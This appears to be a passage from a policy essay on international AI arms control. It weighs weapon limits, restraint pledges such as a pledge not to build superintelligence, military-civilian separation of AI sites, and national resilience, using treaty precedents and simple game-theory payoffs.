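States could leave AI models mixed and limit the weapons that use them, which Hickey considers more workable than limiting the models. His main precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both governments thought these missiles were destabilising, and each was confident it could identify the other's. The treaty lasted until 2019.

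An AI agreement might restrict which missiles, drones or command systems a state could connect to general-purpose models. Inspectors could count the missiles, but they would struggle to confirm which software was inside. The agreement would therefore be stronger if it limited the number or range of the weapons than if it limited only their software. Hickey also suggests that states could bargain across fields. A country might accept limits on a weapon that others can easily count in return for concessions on something harder to see.

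When the danger comes from a visible machine, limiting that machine is simpler than separating all military AI, and it leaves civilian developers free to improve their models. Separation works better when destructive capability depends on specialised knowledge rather than a distinctive weapon. If a model helps to design pathogens, inspectors have no missiles or launchers to count, but a developer may be able to keep some of the necessary knowledge out of civilian versions.

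Hacking is difficult for both approaches because it requires no distinctive weapon and the skill is hard to remove from civilian models. States could still agree to forbid some uses, such as attacks on hospitals or nuclear command systems. These agreements would give other states a clear reason to respond after an attack, though they would not reveal who was preparing one.

### Promising restraint

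Mazarr accepts that a promise between the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress would not remove the danger by itself, because they trust each other too little. He sees the pledge as a base for further measures. The two governments could, for example, cooperate against terrorists who tried to use AI to make biological weapons. Washington could also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that others did not expect it to dominate them.

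One clear advantage of such a pledge over separation is that states would not have to agree on which AI was military. India and Pakistan made a similar pledge in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement applies to reactors and other nuclear facilities, whether civilian or military, and the two countries have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. It has survived several crises, though neither country has had to honour it in an all-out war.

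Katzke and Futerman want more demanding restraint, in which states agree not to build superintelligence at all. They compare the situation to a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate but will race if it expects the other to race. Suppose each state gains 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 2 and the other gets nothing. A state would then do better to hold back if it thought the chance of its rival doing the same was more than about 11 per cent.

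This result depends heavily on how much a state could gain by racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would cooperate. If it were worth more than 10, a state would always do better by cheating on a cooperative rival than by cooperating, so trust would not be enough. People who expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may well put the value that high, although Katzke and Futerman reply that war, loss of control and upheaval at home would greatly reduce the winner's gains.

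*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the competition and finds that shared risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. A state that would suffer from a rival's accident has some reason to help prevent it.

Katzke and Futerman think states could verify an agreement because a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and would have little connection with the rest of the economy. This could be true of a government crash programme with its own enormous data centres, but it is less convincing for a company that built superintelligence by steadily improving a product it already sold to the public.

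Separation gives a rival evidence rather than only a promise when the rival mainly fears military use and can inspect the sites that a state calls civilian. If the rival fears the growth of AI itself, even an honest label would not address that fear, and an agreement about the pace of development or about attacks would be more useful. States could also combine the two approaches by promising never to attack inspected civilian sites, which would give the sites' owners a reason to accept inspection.

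### Building resilience

Resilience means being able to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. Mazarr would protect AI systems by hardening data centres, spreading them out, hiding some and keeping spare capacity. He would also strengthen power grids, computer security and disaster recovery across society. He compares this with the Cold War, when each superpower could still retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither had much to gain from launching one.

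Frelinger and Mueller propose combining resilience with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy is meant to work however the technology develops, so it does not depend on correctly forecasting when a decisive advantage might arrive.

Resilience reduces dangers that labels barely affect. In the example of the three labelled sites, the rival lost 15 by attacking and had a 60 per cent chance of success. If its own defences halved the loss it expected from a hostile programme, from 100 to 50, it would be tempted to attack only if it thought the chance that the programme was hostile was at least 50 per cent, rather than 25. Spare data centres would also make a country a less rewarding target. Resilience also helps against terrorists and accidents, and a country can start building it without anyone else's agreement.

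It may also bring benefits that make up for the effort. Jackson's (2026) RAND report, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that if damaging AI incidents become common, countries that cope well with them will gain an advantage over those that do not. Even modest differences in resilience could become decisive over time.

However, some kinds of resilience conflict with labelling. Hidden and scattered data centres are harder to destroy, but they are also harder for a rival to identify as civilian. A state that wanted both resilience and labelling could list its civilian sites publicly and protect them with backup power, stronger security and spare capacity instead of hiding them.

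Defences can frighten rivals too, because a country that could survive any retaliation might feel freer to attack. This is one reason missile defences have alarmed nuclear powers. Frelinger and Mueller recommend means of countering AI-enabled forces. These would probably include military AI, which a rival could mistake for preparation for war. Labelling the work would show where it was being done, but the rival would still have to judge whether it was defensive.

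Resilience is the safer choice when nobody can verify labels or keep dangerous skills out of civilian models, as is roughly the case with hacking today. Separation becomes more attractive when defence is slow or expensive. Rebuilding a power grid or preparing to make vaccines for unknown diseases could take many years, whereas a government could declare its existing AI sites in months. That speed could be valuable if a rival were already close to attacking and would accept inspection as evidence.
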